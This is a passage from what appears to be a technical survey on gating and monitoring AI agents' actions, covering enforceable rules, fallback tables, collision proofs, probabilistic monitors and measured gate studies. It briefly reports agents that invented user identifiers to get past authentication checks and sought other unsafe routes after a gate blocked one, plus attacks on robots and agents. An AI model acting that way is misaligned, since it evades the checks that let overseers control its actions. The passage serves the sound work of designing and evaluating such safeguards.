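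Hiding the reason for a rejection also makes honest recovery harder. In the *LedgerAgent* case, the gate returned its reason for blocking the cancellation, and the booking agent explained the policy to the customer. With a generic error, the agent might have told the customer to try again later. A planner that mistakes a rejection for a technical fault will also look for other ways to perform the forbidden action. KAIJU's micro-planner is designed to look for alternatives after a failure, which is the wrong response to a rejection.

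The better default is for the gate to return the reason when the rule is public or the agent can act on it, as with a fare condition or a missing approval. For rules that detect attacks, the gate can return only a message that the action is forbidden and must not be retried. In both cases, the dispatcher has the real cause and can enforce the retry limit.

### Triggers, limits and next steps

The table applies these rules to the booking agent. The numbers are illustrative, and an operator would set them based on how harmful a delay or a wrong action would be.

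| Trigger | Response | Limit | Next step if the limit is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary tool error | Wait, then resend the saved request with the same identifier | 3 attempts | Replan |
| Permanent tool error | Replan with the error message | 2 new plans | Compensate completed steps and escalate |
| Timeout on a read | Read again | 3 attempts | Replan or escalate |
| Timeout on a change | Resend with the same identifier, or look up the outcome | 3 attempts within 10 minutes | Mark the outcome as unknown, hold dependent steps and escalate |
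| Rejection by the gate | Replan with the reason, or ask for approval | 3 rejections in a row | Move to Propose mode |
| 20 tool calls in one turn | End the turn and report it | 2 capped turns in a session | End the run and escalate |
| Exhausted budget | Start nothing new, and complete or compensate the current change | 5 reserved calls | End the run and give a person the record |
| Alarm from a monitor | Block changes and move to Read mode | No automatic retry | A person decides what to undo and when to resume |
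| Crash | Settle open operations before the agent continues | No resending while an outcome is unknown | Escalate what remains unknown |

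## What can be proved about a gated agent, and on what assumptions

Tests cover only some of the situations an agent will meet, whereas a proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions. A proof about a gate can show that the agent never takes a certain bad step, but not that it finishes its task, because the gate can't make the planner produce a better proposal after refusing one.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

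Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps a program has taken so far and can stop the next one. All such rules are safety properties, which means that any violation occurs at an identifiable step and nothing that happens later can undo it. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has to remember only whether the program has read a file. It allows everything before the first read and blocks any attempt to send a message afterwards.

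A gate can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether the confirmation will come. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may spend the money and never confirm the payment, but blocking it also stops agents that would have confirmed. Software that held the payment back until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but a confirmation often needs a receipt that only the payment produces.

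No monitor can enforce the rule that nobody waits forever, because any wait could still end. Schneider notes that a maximum waiting time, by contrast, is a safety property. It is violated at a definite moment, when the deadline passes. But a gate can't prevent this violation by blocking an action, as it can block an email, because time passes anyway. Enforcing a deadline therefore requires a fallback that starts early enough to meet it.

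Some rules depend on what would have happened in other runs. Suppose an agent that has read a secret plan emails a colleague that a meeting has moved. The email reveals nothing about the plan if the agent would have sent it whatever the plan contained, but if the agent sends it only when the plan has approval, the colleague can learn of the approval. A gate has access to only one run, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so it has to apply a stricter rule, such as FORGE's ban on outside emails that depend on both a secret and untrusted text. The stricter rule also blocks some harmless emails.

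Making a rule stricter never causes a violation of a safety property, and several gates in a row enforce all their rules. But as Schneider points out, the strictest rule allows nothing. A proof that no violation occurs therefore doesn't show that the agent is useful.

Ray also requires that a gate never block or alter a run that obeys the policy. A fixed gate can meet this requirement only if the policy is a safety property and the gate stores enough information to identify every permitted beginning of a run. To enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, for example, the gate needs a running total for each recipient and day. A gate that stores only the latest transfer would let an agent exceed the limit through several small transfers.

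### When the gate relies on a fallible judgement

The enforcement results assume that the facts a rule depends on have been determined correctly. A program can add up transfers exactly, but a rule against emailing personal information depends on a judgement about whether the text contains any.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an experiment that shows the difference between checking plans with a fixed program and checking them with a language model. GPT-4, a model from 2023, planned how to rearrange a set of blocks, and its first plan was valid for 40 of 100 problems. A fixed program checked each plan against the rules of the task, so it could block every invalid plan before it reached the robot, however many GPT-4 produced. When GPT-4 judged the plans itself, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected 1 of 55 valid ones.

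Even the fixed program proves only that a plan obeys the written rules. If the rules don't mention that a block is slippery, a valid plan can still end with the block on the floor. Samani and Atkeson similarly note that filters that check a robot's movements block only the violations their model can predict.

Even if the judge makes mistakes, mathematics can give the best possible trade-off between misses and false blocks. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, to a single decision with fixed evidence. For each miss rate, there is a lowest rate of false blocks that any combination of rules can achieve with that evidence. Once a gate reaches that limit, its designer can improve it only by giving it more information, such as the recipient's employer.

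A designer can also bound the miss rate by conformal calibration, which sets the gate's threshold from scored examples of real violations. With *n* examples, the smallest miss rate the method can certify without blocking every action is 1/(*n* + 1), so a limit of 1 percent requires at least 99 examples. The bound assumes that new violations resemble the examples, and an attacker who rewords a forbidden email to look harmless breaks that assumption.

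Blocking also changes what the agent proposes next. Two agents might make identical proposals without a gate, but after a rejection one gives up and the other tries a different route. Ray shows that recordings of ungated runs can't in general determine how safe or useful the gated agent will be. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports that agents in a customer-service benchmark invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and found other unsafe routes after a gate had blocked the direct one.

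### How a mode limits the achievable reward

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. Suppose a rover at a depot has to deliver a parcel. Delivering it earns 20 points, damaging the rover loses 20, and either outcome ends the task.

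| Action at the depot | Cost | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Take the shortcut | 1 | 95% delivery, 5% damage |
| Take the long route | 3 | 90% delivery, 10% return to the depot |
| Wait | 0 | The rover stays at the depot |

The best achievable total from a state *s* is

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* in *A*(*s*) of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)],

where *A*(*s*) is the set of available actions, *r* the immediate reward, and *P* the probability of reaching the next state *s*′. The shortcut is worth −1 + 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 17. The long route may bring the rover back to the depot, so its value *L* satisfies *L* = −3 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1*L*, which gives about 16.7. Waiting forever is worth 0.

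An execution mode replaces *A*(*s*) with a smaller set. If it removes the shortcut, the best total falls from 17 to 16.7 and the chance of damage falls from 5 percent to zero. If it permits only waiting, the best total is 0. But if damage subtracts 100 points instead of 20, the shortcut yields 13, so removing it doesn't lower the best total.

A mode that only removes actions can never raise the best possible total, because every strategy it permits was already available and would have earned the same. It can still improve the results of a real planner, which may not choose the best strategy. For example, when the penalty for damage is 100, a planner that always takes the shortcut earns 13 without the restriction and 16.7 with it. A mode that adds an action, such as asking a person, can raise the best possible total.

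A limit on expected harm is less strict than a ban. If the operator accepts damage in at most 2 percent of deliveries, the rover can take the shortcut on a random 40 percent of them and the long route on the rest. Its average reward is then 0.4 × 17 + 0.6 × 16.7, or about 16.8. A decision problem with this kind of limit is usually called a constrained Markov decision process. The limit suits harms that the operator is willing to trade against reward. For a hard constraint, the mode has to remove the action.

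### Five claimed results for a single agent

Ramaswamy and Wang claim to have proved five results about a single agent in their system of gears, utility gating and fallback. Their abstract names the results without defining them or listing their assumptions, so the meanings and assumptions in this table are inferred from the names and from what each proof would normally need.

| Claimed result | Likely meaning (inferred) | What it must assume (inferred) |
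|---|---|---|
| Monotonic stability | A chosen measure of deviation never rises from one step to the next | The gate knows the true state and predicts each action's effect correctly |
| Execution safety | No action that breaks a hard constraint takes effect | Nothing can bypass the gate, its information is current, and the constraints cover the harm |
| Eventual stabilization | After a fault, the system settles within a finite time | New faults stop for long enough, and recovery makes a minimum amount of progress at each step |
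| Fallback completeness | Every error event leads to a prepared response | The list of events is complete, the system detects each one, and the response works |
| Equivalence to a gear-constrained Markov decision process | The system behaves like a decision process in which the current gear limits the actions | The state includes everything that affects what happens next, and the probabilities stay fixed |

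Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from where it should settle. For the rover, this could be the distance left to its destination. If the gate uses straight-line distance and rejects any step that increases it, the rover will get stuck at a wall it has to drive around. Measuring distance along a passable route avoids this.

Monotonic stability doesn't imply that the rover arrives, because the remaining distance could stay the same forever. Even if the distance falls with every step, the rover may not arrive. If its steps shrink from half a metre to a quarter, an eighth and so on, it never covers a full metre. Eventual stabilization needs a minimum step. If the rover has 10 metres to go and each step covers at least half a metre, it needs at most 20 steps.

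Execution safety fails when the gate's information is out of date. In the conveyor tests, for example, a gate without a check in the controller started lines that were paused. A proof can exclude this case by assuming that the information is current, but the engineer then has to ensure that it is.

A designer can make a list of error events complete by adding a final entry for anything unexpected, with stopping as the response. Stopping then has to be safe in every state where the unexpected might happen, and it isn't for a robot in mid-stride. Detection can also fail, as it did in the Cruise taxi, which had a response for the kind of collision its software reported, but the software had misclassified the impact.

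The equivalence result would let engineers apply established methods for decision processes to the whole system. The state must then include the execution mode and anything that can change it. If three rejections in a row demote the booking agent, the state must include a count of consecutive rejections. If a language model drives the agent, the conversation so far also affects the next proposal, so a short description such as "reservation open, Routine mode" is incomplete. A model update can change the probabilities in the decision process and require a new analysis.

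On level ground, a rover that never moves could satisfy the first four results. It breaks no constraint, its deviation doesn't grow, it has already settled, and it responds to every error by standing still. The results are still useful because they would rule out the failures the gate is meant to prevent. Engineers need a separate argument or a test to show that the agent also does its work.

### Gating several agents

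Ramaswamy and Wang extend the design to several agents through consensus gating and separate gear authority for each agent. They claim that this extension, combined with further control methods, guarantees zero collisions "under the stated assumptions". The abstract doesn't define consensus gating, but judging by the name, it probably means that an action goes ahead only when enough agents approve it.

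How much this helps depends on the voting rule. Suppose each of three robots has a monitor that detects 90 percent of bad actions and wrongly objects to 5 percent of good ones. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule for approval | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor decides | 10% | 5% |
| At least two of three approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three approve | 0.1% | 14.3% |

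If all three monitors use the same faulty camera, they make the same mistakes and voting doesn't help. Language models can share errors too. Samani and Atkeson cite a study of molecule design in which every tested model underestimated the same quantity. Voting also takes time and needs working communication, so a robot should be able to stop without waiting for the others to agree.

When each robot has separate authority, the system can demote a faulty one while the others keep working, but it must notify them of the demotion. For example, if one arm loses permission to move while passing a part to another, the second arm needs a fallback for the unfinished handover.

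Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a full proof of collision avoidance without voting. Each robot has its own advanced controller, safe controller and decision module, as in the single-robot version. The modules also take account of nearby robots. Two robots count as recoverable if they could still brake before coming too close:

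*D* − *v*²/(4*a*) ≥ *D*min.

Here *D* is the distance between the two robots, *v* the speed at which they approach each other, *a* each robot's maximum deceleration, and *D*min the smallest safe distance. The factor is 4 instead of 2 because both robots brake.

In the paper's main simulation, each robot has a top speed of 2.5, a maximum deceleration of 5 and a minimum distance of 2, in the paper's units. Two robots driving straight at each other close at a speed of 5, so they must start braking while they are at least 2 + 25/20 = 3.25 apart. A robot detects others within a distance of 4, and the gap can shrink by 0.5 in one control period of 0.1 seconds, so the robot may have only one chance to switch in time.

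The robots can't tell each other what they are about to do, so Mehmood and colleagues divide the required braking equally. If two robots together have to slow their approach by 4 m/s², each contributes 2 m/s². This guarantees the total but excludes some safe combinations. If one robot carries a heavy load and can contribute only 1 m/s², the equal division fails even though the other could contribute 3 m/s².

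By the theorem, the robots never come too close if every robot runs the architecture, all have the same physical model, and they start from recoverable positions. In the collision examples, each robot also measures its neighbours' positions and speeds accurately. So the proof doesn't cover a warehouse with a human-driven forklift or robots of different makes.

The argument requires the safe controller to always find a command that satisfies the constraints for all neighbours at once, but a robot with others on several sides may have no such command. The underlying theorem also assumes continuous control, whereas the robots hold each command for a whole control period, so an engineer would need an additional margin for what changes during that period.

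In a simulated flock of 15 robots, a common flocking method repeatedly brought robots too close together during the first 40 seconds. With the architecture added, all the robots stayed far enough apart, and the safe controllers were in control for only 2.47 percent of the time on average. This was a single 50-second run from one set of starting positions, so it illustrates the theorem but is a weak test of it. The architecture also doesn't guarantee progress, so two robots that meet in a narrow corridor may both stop permanently.

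Shared records are another way to coordinate robots. The design in *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) keeps the mission's lasting structure in one record, and current events and temporary constraints in another. A third, derived structure shows how the work in progress is coupled, and the system uses it for fixed checks and limited changes to the mission. Shared records can help prevent contradictory plans, but every robot then depends on the records being correct.

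### The simulated UR5 cell

Ramaswamy and Wang tested their system on a simulated assembly cell with three UR5 robot arms. Over 10,000 randomly generated episodes, it detected 99.6 percent of anomalies, compared with 2.1 percent for a single-agent baseline, and detected them 3.5 times faster. In the abstract, they also report a formal certificate for the safety of the physical workspace.

Chance doesn't explain a difference this large. If each episode contained one anomaly, the sampling error on 99.6 percent would be about 0.1 percentage points. The weak baseline is a bigger problem. A detector that raised an alarm at random in 2.1 percent of episodes would match it, so beating the baseline doesn't show that the new system is better than an ordinary alarm for position errors. The comparison also changes several things at once, so it doesn't separate the effect of consensus gating from that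 of having three agents or different alarm thresholds.

The abstract gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a detector that always raises an alarm would detect every anomaly. Suppose 1 percent of production cycles contain a fault and the system detects 99.6 percent of them. If it also raised false alarms in 5 percent of normal cycles, only 17 percent of its alarms would be real. If it did so in 0.1 percent of normal cycles, 91 percent of its alarms would be real. Staff would probably begin to ignore the alarms at the higher false-alarm rate but could work with them at the lower one.

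The speed comparison is also unclear because the baseline missed nearly all the anomalies. The comparison either covers only the few the baseline detected or includes an assigned delay for those it missed, and these methods could give very different results.

The sizes of the simulated faults have a basis in real measurements. *Degradation Measurement of Robot Arm Position Accuracy*, a dataset from the US standards institute NIST, records how far a UR5 robot arm's tool was from its intended position at different temperatures, loads and speeds. During one cold start, for example, the joints warmed from about 25 to 35 degrees Celsius in two hours. But the dataset covers one robot repeating a programmed movement. It has no handovers between arms, lost messages or bad plans from a language model, so the simulation's designers had to choose how often faults occur and how they spread through the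 cell.

The simulation therefore supports only the conclusion that the system detects the faults its designers simulated and the baseline doesn't. The certificate likewise covers only cells that match its model. The preprint was awaiting submission to a journal when it appeared in July 2026, and the abstract mentions no physical test.

### Predicting violations when certainty is unavailable

A household robot might be allowed to leave the kitchen for a minute while the stove is on, but not for ten. No single step towards the front door is forbidden, and the robot can't be sure how long its errand will take. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by estimating the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervening when that probability falls below a threshold.

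The monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often recorded runs moved from one combination of facts to another. In one example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, which gives a probability of 16.85 percent. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

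Suppose the robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. At each step it has a 60 percent chance of returning and turning the stove off, a 30 percent chance of staying away, and a 10 percent chance of exceeding the time limit. The probability *u* of an eventual violation satisfies

*u* = 0.1 + 0.3*u*,

so *u* is about 0.14 and the probability of staying safe is 0.86. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 intervenes, and one with a threshold of 0.7 doesn't.

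The monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. Stopping works like a gate, whereas a warning leaves the decision to the planner, which may ignore it. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an old model.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
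| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs but also kept the agent from completing most tasks. Warning the agent at 0.9 was better on both measures than stopping it at 0.5, because the agent could often change its plan and continue. About one run in seven was still unsafe with the warning, so a warning can't replace a hard constraint where the harm would be serious.

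The researchers also tested the monitor in a driving simulator, with a conventional driving system instead of a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives from six scenarios and warned of every violation in seven others. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violations, three of them with less than a second to spare. Since one calculation took about 0.1 seconds, the shortest warning would have arrived too late. At a threshold of 0.7, one warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but the monitor raised false alarms on all the safe drives.

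The method comes with a statistical guarantee about the learned chain. With enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true value with 95 percent confidence, so an estimate of 0.9 could mean a true probability of 0.8. The household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the stronger form of this guarantee, and the driving models between 185 and 1,016 for a weaker one. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 per task or scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the models they tested. An event that happens in 3 percent of runs has a 40 percent chance of not appearing in 30 runs.

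More runs wouldn't correct a poor choice of facts. If the state records only that the robot is away, the chain makes the same predictions whether the robot has been gone one minute or nine. Adding facts helps, but each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so 20 of them allow more than a million. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* therefore distinguishes checking single actions, which most current systems do, from assuring the safety of a whole task, which none does reliably at scale.

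When a robot is unsure what the user wants, it can limit the risk by asking. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a planner in which a language model scores several possible next actions. The designers calibrate a threshold on example instructions with known answers, so that the actions above it include the correct one with a chosen probability. If only one action scores above the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose.

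KnowNo's guarantee holds only on average, and only if new instructions resemble the calibration examples. If a fifth of all instructions are hard, a planner with a 95 percent guarantee could be right on every easy instruction and on only 75 percent of the hard ones. An operator who needs the guarantee to hold for hard instructions has to calibrate the threshold for them separately.

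## Measuring what a gate prevents and what it costs

A proof applies only where its assumptions hold, so an operator also has to measure how a gate performs on the agent's actual work. A gate that makes few mistakes can still slow the agent down, take up staff time or leave tasks unfinished.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Harmful or forbidden actions the gate allowed, divided by all those the agent proposed | Dividing by all actions, which makes almost any gate look good |
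| False-block rate | Acceptable actions the gate rejected, divided by all acceptable actions the agent proposed | Comparing a rate for all actions with a rate for reviewed actions only |
| Precision | Correct rejections, divided by all rejections | Treating high precision as proof of few misses |
| Task success | Runs that reach the right result without a forbidden change, divided by all runs | Checking only whether the agent finished |
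| Consistency | Share of tasks the agent completes in every one of *k* runs | Reporting only the average over runs |
| Delay | Added time per action, at the median and for the slowest 1 percent | Reporting only the mean |
| Fallback frequency | Runs that use each type of fallback, divided by all runs | Adding brief stops and calls for help together |
| Human time | Minutes spent on approvals, audits and takeovers per 100 tasks | Counting requests instead of minutes |

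An ordinary success rate can include runs that commit the violations a gate is meant to prevent. *SWE-Gate* (2026) tests whether coding agents' repairs work and whether they respect the constraints of a code review. Across four models, 644 repairs passed the functional test, but 221 of them (34.3 percent) violated the review constraints. If an operator ran only the functional test, a gate that stopped those 221 repairs would appear to cut success by a third. Counting only violations is also misleading. PROBGUARD's strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but the agent completed only a tenth of its tasks.

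The mean delay can mislead because most checks are fast but a few wait for a person. If 99 actions each take 3 milliseconds to check and one waits five minutes for approval, the mean is about 3 seconds, even though no action had a delay close to that.

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for the cost of human oversight. In simplified form, the expected cost of a case is

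*C* = *c*A*T* + (*c*H − *c*A)*E*,

where *T* is the average number of decisions in a case, *E* the average number that go to a person, *c*A the cost of an automatic decision and *c*H the cost of a human one. With six decisions per case, 1.5 of them escalated, and costs of $0.05 and $2, a case costs about $3.23, of which $3 pays for the human decisions.

They also distinguish the share of decisions that need no person from the share of cases that need none. If each of six decisions has an independent 10 percent chance of escalation, 90 percent of decisions are automatic, but only 53 percent of cases finish without human involvement. An operator who plans staffing from the first figure will underestimate how many customers have to wait for a person. The formula also uses a fixed cost per human decision. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that a robot that defers too readily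 can overwhelm its operators and add delay. Each human decision then costs more than the fixed value.

### Rare harms and long runs

When harmful actions are rare, most of a gate's rejections can be wrong even if its error rates look low. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, and the gate catches 90 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It then makes 4.5 correct blocks and 9.95 false ones on average, so only 31 percent of its rejections are correct. In general,

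precision = *h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*],

where *h* is the share of proposals that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate.

Catching all five harmful actions would raise precision only to 33 percent. Reducing the false-block rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 82 percent, though the gate would still let through one harmful action in every 2,000 proposals.

A gate with low precision can still be worth using. If a wrong cancellation does 200 units of harm and a false block does 1, the gate in this example prevents 900 units of harm and causes about 10. For seat changes, where an error does 5 units of harm, it prevents only 22.5. If each false block also does 5 units of harm, because the customer has to call back, the gate causes about 50, more than it prevents.

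False blocks also affect whether people keep using the gate. OpenAI accepted somewhat more missed problems in its automatic code reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms, because users bypass a noisy check. This makes sense for a tool that only advises, but a miss before an irreversible action does more harm, so the designer should look for better rules before accepting more misses.

Small error rates also add up over a long run. With a false-block rate of 1 percent and independent errors, the chance that a run of 50 acceptable actions meets at least one false block is

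1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395,

or about 39 percent. At a rate of 0.4 percent, it's 18 percent. Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer runs may be affected, but those runs will meet several false blocks each. If one false block ends the run, these figures are also the share of runs lost. If the agent can try another permitted action, the usual cost is one extra step.

### Disagreement about what counts as harmful

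Both error rates depend on someone deciding which actions were acceptable, and people often disagree. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people independently judged whether an agent had been authorised to make each of 106 changes in simulated office work. They reached a clear majority on only 78 changes and chose "unsure" in 75 of their 318 ratings. The benchmark's own label matched the majority in 72 of those 78 cases.

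A gate that always agreed with that majority would therefore appear wrong in 6 of 78 cases, or 8 percent. With labels of this quality, a difference between miss rates of 2 and 4 percent means little. An operator can reduce the problem by writing down the rules before the test, having two people label each action, and reporting disputed actions separately. If many actions remain in dispute, the agent should probably ask before taking them.

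### The airline gate study

Reddy and colleagues provide the most complete evidence that a gate can improve an agent's work. Most of their airline agent's failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool error.

They put four fixed rules in front of the tools that change reservations. The gates block:

- cancellations that the airline's policy doesn't allow;
- baggage changes that break the allowance or charge the wrong price;
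- any change to the number of passengers;
- changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

Each of 50 tasks ran five times with the gates and five times without them, and the code was otherwise the same. A second language model played the customer.

| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 points (4.0 to 21.2) |
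| gpt-4o-mini, replication | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 points (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 points (0.4 to 20.8) |

The replication used new random seeds, so luck in individual runs is unlikely to explain the gain. But it used the same 50 tasks, and its interval is as wide as the original's despite three times as many runs. Most of the uncertainty must therefore come from the choice of tasks, and only new tasks can reduce it. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy but tested them on the tasks they had worked with, and they say a test on unseen tasks would be the better check.

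The gain occurred mainly where the gates rejected something. On the 26 tasks with at least one rejection, success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, which could be chance. Weighting each gain by its share of tasks gives

0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 ≈ 12.4 points.

About 10 of the 12.4 points therefore come from tasks where a gate intervened, and 10 is a more cautious estimate of the gates' contribution.

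#### Consistency over five runs

Reddy and colleagues measured consistency with pass_k, the estimated probability that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. For a task with *c* successes in *n* runs, pass_k is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of all *n* runs. A task with four successes in five runs scores 80 percent for *k* = 1, 60 percent for *k* = 2 and zero for *k* = 5. The benchmark averages these scores over all tasks.

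For *k* = 5, the score rose from 8 to 26 percent, so the agent completed 13 of the 50 tasks every time with the gates and 4 without them. This relative improvement is larger than the one in average success. But the gated agent still failed at least once on 37 tasks, which is far too often for an airline to leave it unsupervised.

#### The stronger model

The agent based on gpt-5.2, since replaced by newer models, still proposed changes that the gates rejected in 43 of 250 runs. On the 18 tasks where this happened, the success rate doubled from 33.3 to 66.7 percent. On the others it fell slightly, from 76.9 to 74.4 percent. The overall gain is weaker evidence than the result for gpt-4o-mini because its interval nearly reaches zero and the researchers did not replicate it. The agent did worse on three tasks where the gates intervened, so rules chosen for one model may block too much for another.

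#### Auditing each gate

To find out which rules were responsible, Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution also avoided that call. For this analysis, they added a fifth rule, on basic economy fares, to the four in the main test. They also removed one gate at a time and measured the change in success.

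| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision | Change in success without this gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate clearly needs a new rule. The paper also concludes that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain, but the last column supports this only weakly. Removing that gate lowered success by only 2 points, while the four gates together raised it by 12.4. Removing the passenger gate raised success by 4 points, although all its rejections were correct. Differences of this size are probably mostly noise, since the interval for the main result is 17 points wide.

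Better evidence for the cancellation gate comes from a task in which the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Gated agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and ungated agents in at most one of 16. The audit doesn't give a miss rate, because it covers only the calls the gates rejected.

On the tasks where a gate intervened to block a forbidden call, the gpt-4o-mini agent still failed two thirds of its runs, including every run of the task in which it kept repeating rejected proposals. Some of the recoveries may also have come from the explanation that accompanied each rejection, but the study didn't test gates that blocked calls without giving a reason.

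#### Two tests without a gain

Gates should help only where the tools don't enforce the rules themselves, and two control tests are consistent with this. In the same benchmark's retail tasks, the tools already refuse forbidden changes. Adding gates there reduced the number of successful runs from 40 to 37 of 64, largely because a bug in one gate blocked corrected attempts that the tool would have accepted. BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, mostly returns errors for bad calls. A gate that checked whether each call matched a defined function rejected nothing in 200 test cases. The success rate was 52.5 percent without the gate and 51.0 percent with it.

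The size of the gain also depends on the tasks chosen. It was 30 points, instead of 12.4, on eight airline tasks selected for this type of failure. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools and tasks that lead agents to break rules, but found none, so their result comes from one domain. An operator can test whether it is likely to apply by submitting a few forbidden calls to a test copy of each tool and seeing whether the tool refuses them.

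### Instructions instead of enforcement

The airline study didn't test whether a clearer prompt would have produced the same gain. In the rover experiment, putting the workflow rules in the prompt changed almost nothing, but instructions can help with other kinds of failure. *When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) tested a written procedure of about 5,200 characters on simulated healthcare administration. No gate in the experiments could block an action, so the study has no miss rate or false-block rate.

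The procedure raised success on requests for an insurer's prior approval from 24 to 40 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 12 to 32 percent for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.7-code. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7 of 25 tasks with and without it. The procedure lowered Gemini's average score on the insurer's side of the same process by 0.248 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each group had only 25 tasks, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the mix of gains and losses is a reason to test such a procedure on each model and type of work.

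Qwen3.6, a smaller model, completed 4 of 20 tasks instead of 2 when given a one-sentence instruction to reread every change it made, and 1 with the full procedure. None of these differences is statistically reliable. Still, rereading a record after changing it takes little effort and could reveal that the change failed to save. It wouldn't prevent a forbidden cancellation, because the record would show exactly what the agent intended.

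To measure what enforcement adds, an operator should therefore test three versions of the agent: one with its usual prompt, one with the gate's rules added to that prompt, and one with the added rules and the gate switched on. The difference in results between the last two is the gain from enforcement.

### AgentSpec and RoboGuard

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec, the rule language from the bank transfer example, on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. Their hand-written rules flagged 333 of these programs. The detection rate is 91 percent if we exclude two categories in which the agent's programs didn't contain the intended fault, which is in line with the paper's claim of over 90 percent. But the rules caught only 3 of 25 programs with side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information indirectly, for example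 through timing. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so the precision was 83 percent.

For a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the robot carried out between 0 and 79 percent of these tasks, depending on the category. With the rules, success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent, a modest loss if the hazards are serious. In eight driving scenarios based on traffic violations, every run with the rules complied with the law. For the coding agent, evaluating the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds, while an average run took 25.4 seconds. The evaluation time excludes any wait for a person to approve an action.

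Rules written by a language model were less reliable. OpenAI's o1, an old model, wrote rules that caught 87 percent of risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, the paper reports 95.6 percent precision and 71.0 percent recall (the share of hazards caught), but elsewhere it contradicts this by giving 95.6 percent as the share of hazards caught. One generated rule banned all pouring to prevent spills, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Tests on safe tasks can reveal this kind of mistake.

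*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks a robot's whole plan before the robot starts. A language model first turns general safety rules into precise restrictions for the robot's current surroundings. This model doesn't receive the user's messages, so a malicious request can't influence it directly. A fixed program then compares the plan with the restrictions and replaces the plan if it violates them.

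Under attacks meant to make a wheeled robot behave dangerously, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92.3 percent to below 2.5 percent, with no reported loss of performance on safe plans. The 92.3 percent was measured under attack, so it does not measure how often the robot would endanger people in normal use. A proof guarantees that the final plan satisfies the restrictions written by a language model, but those restrictions can still leave out a hazard.

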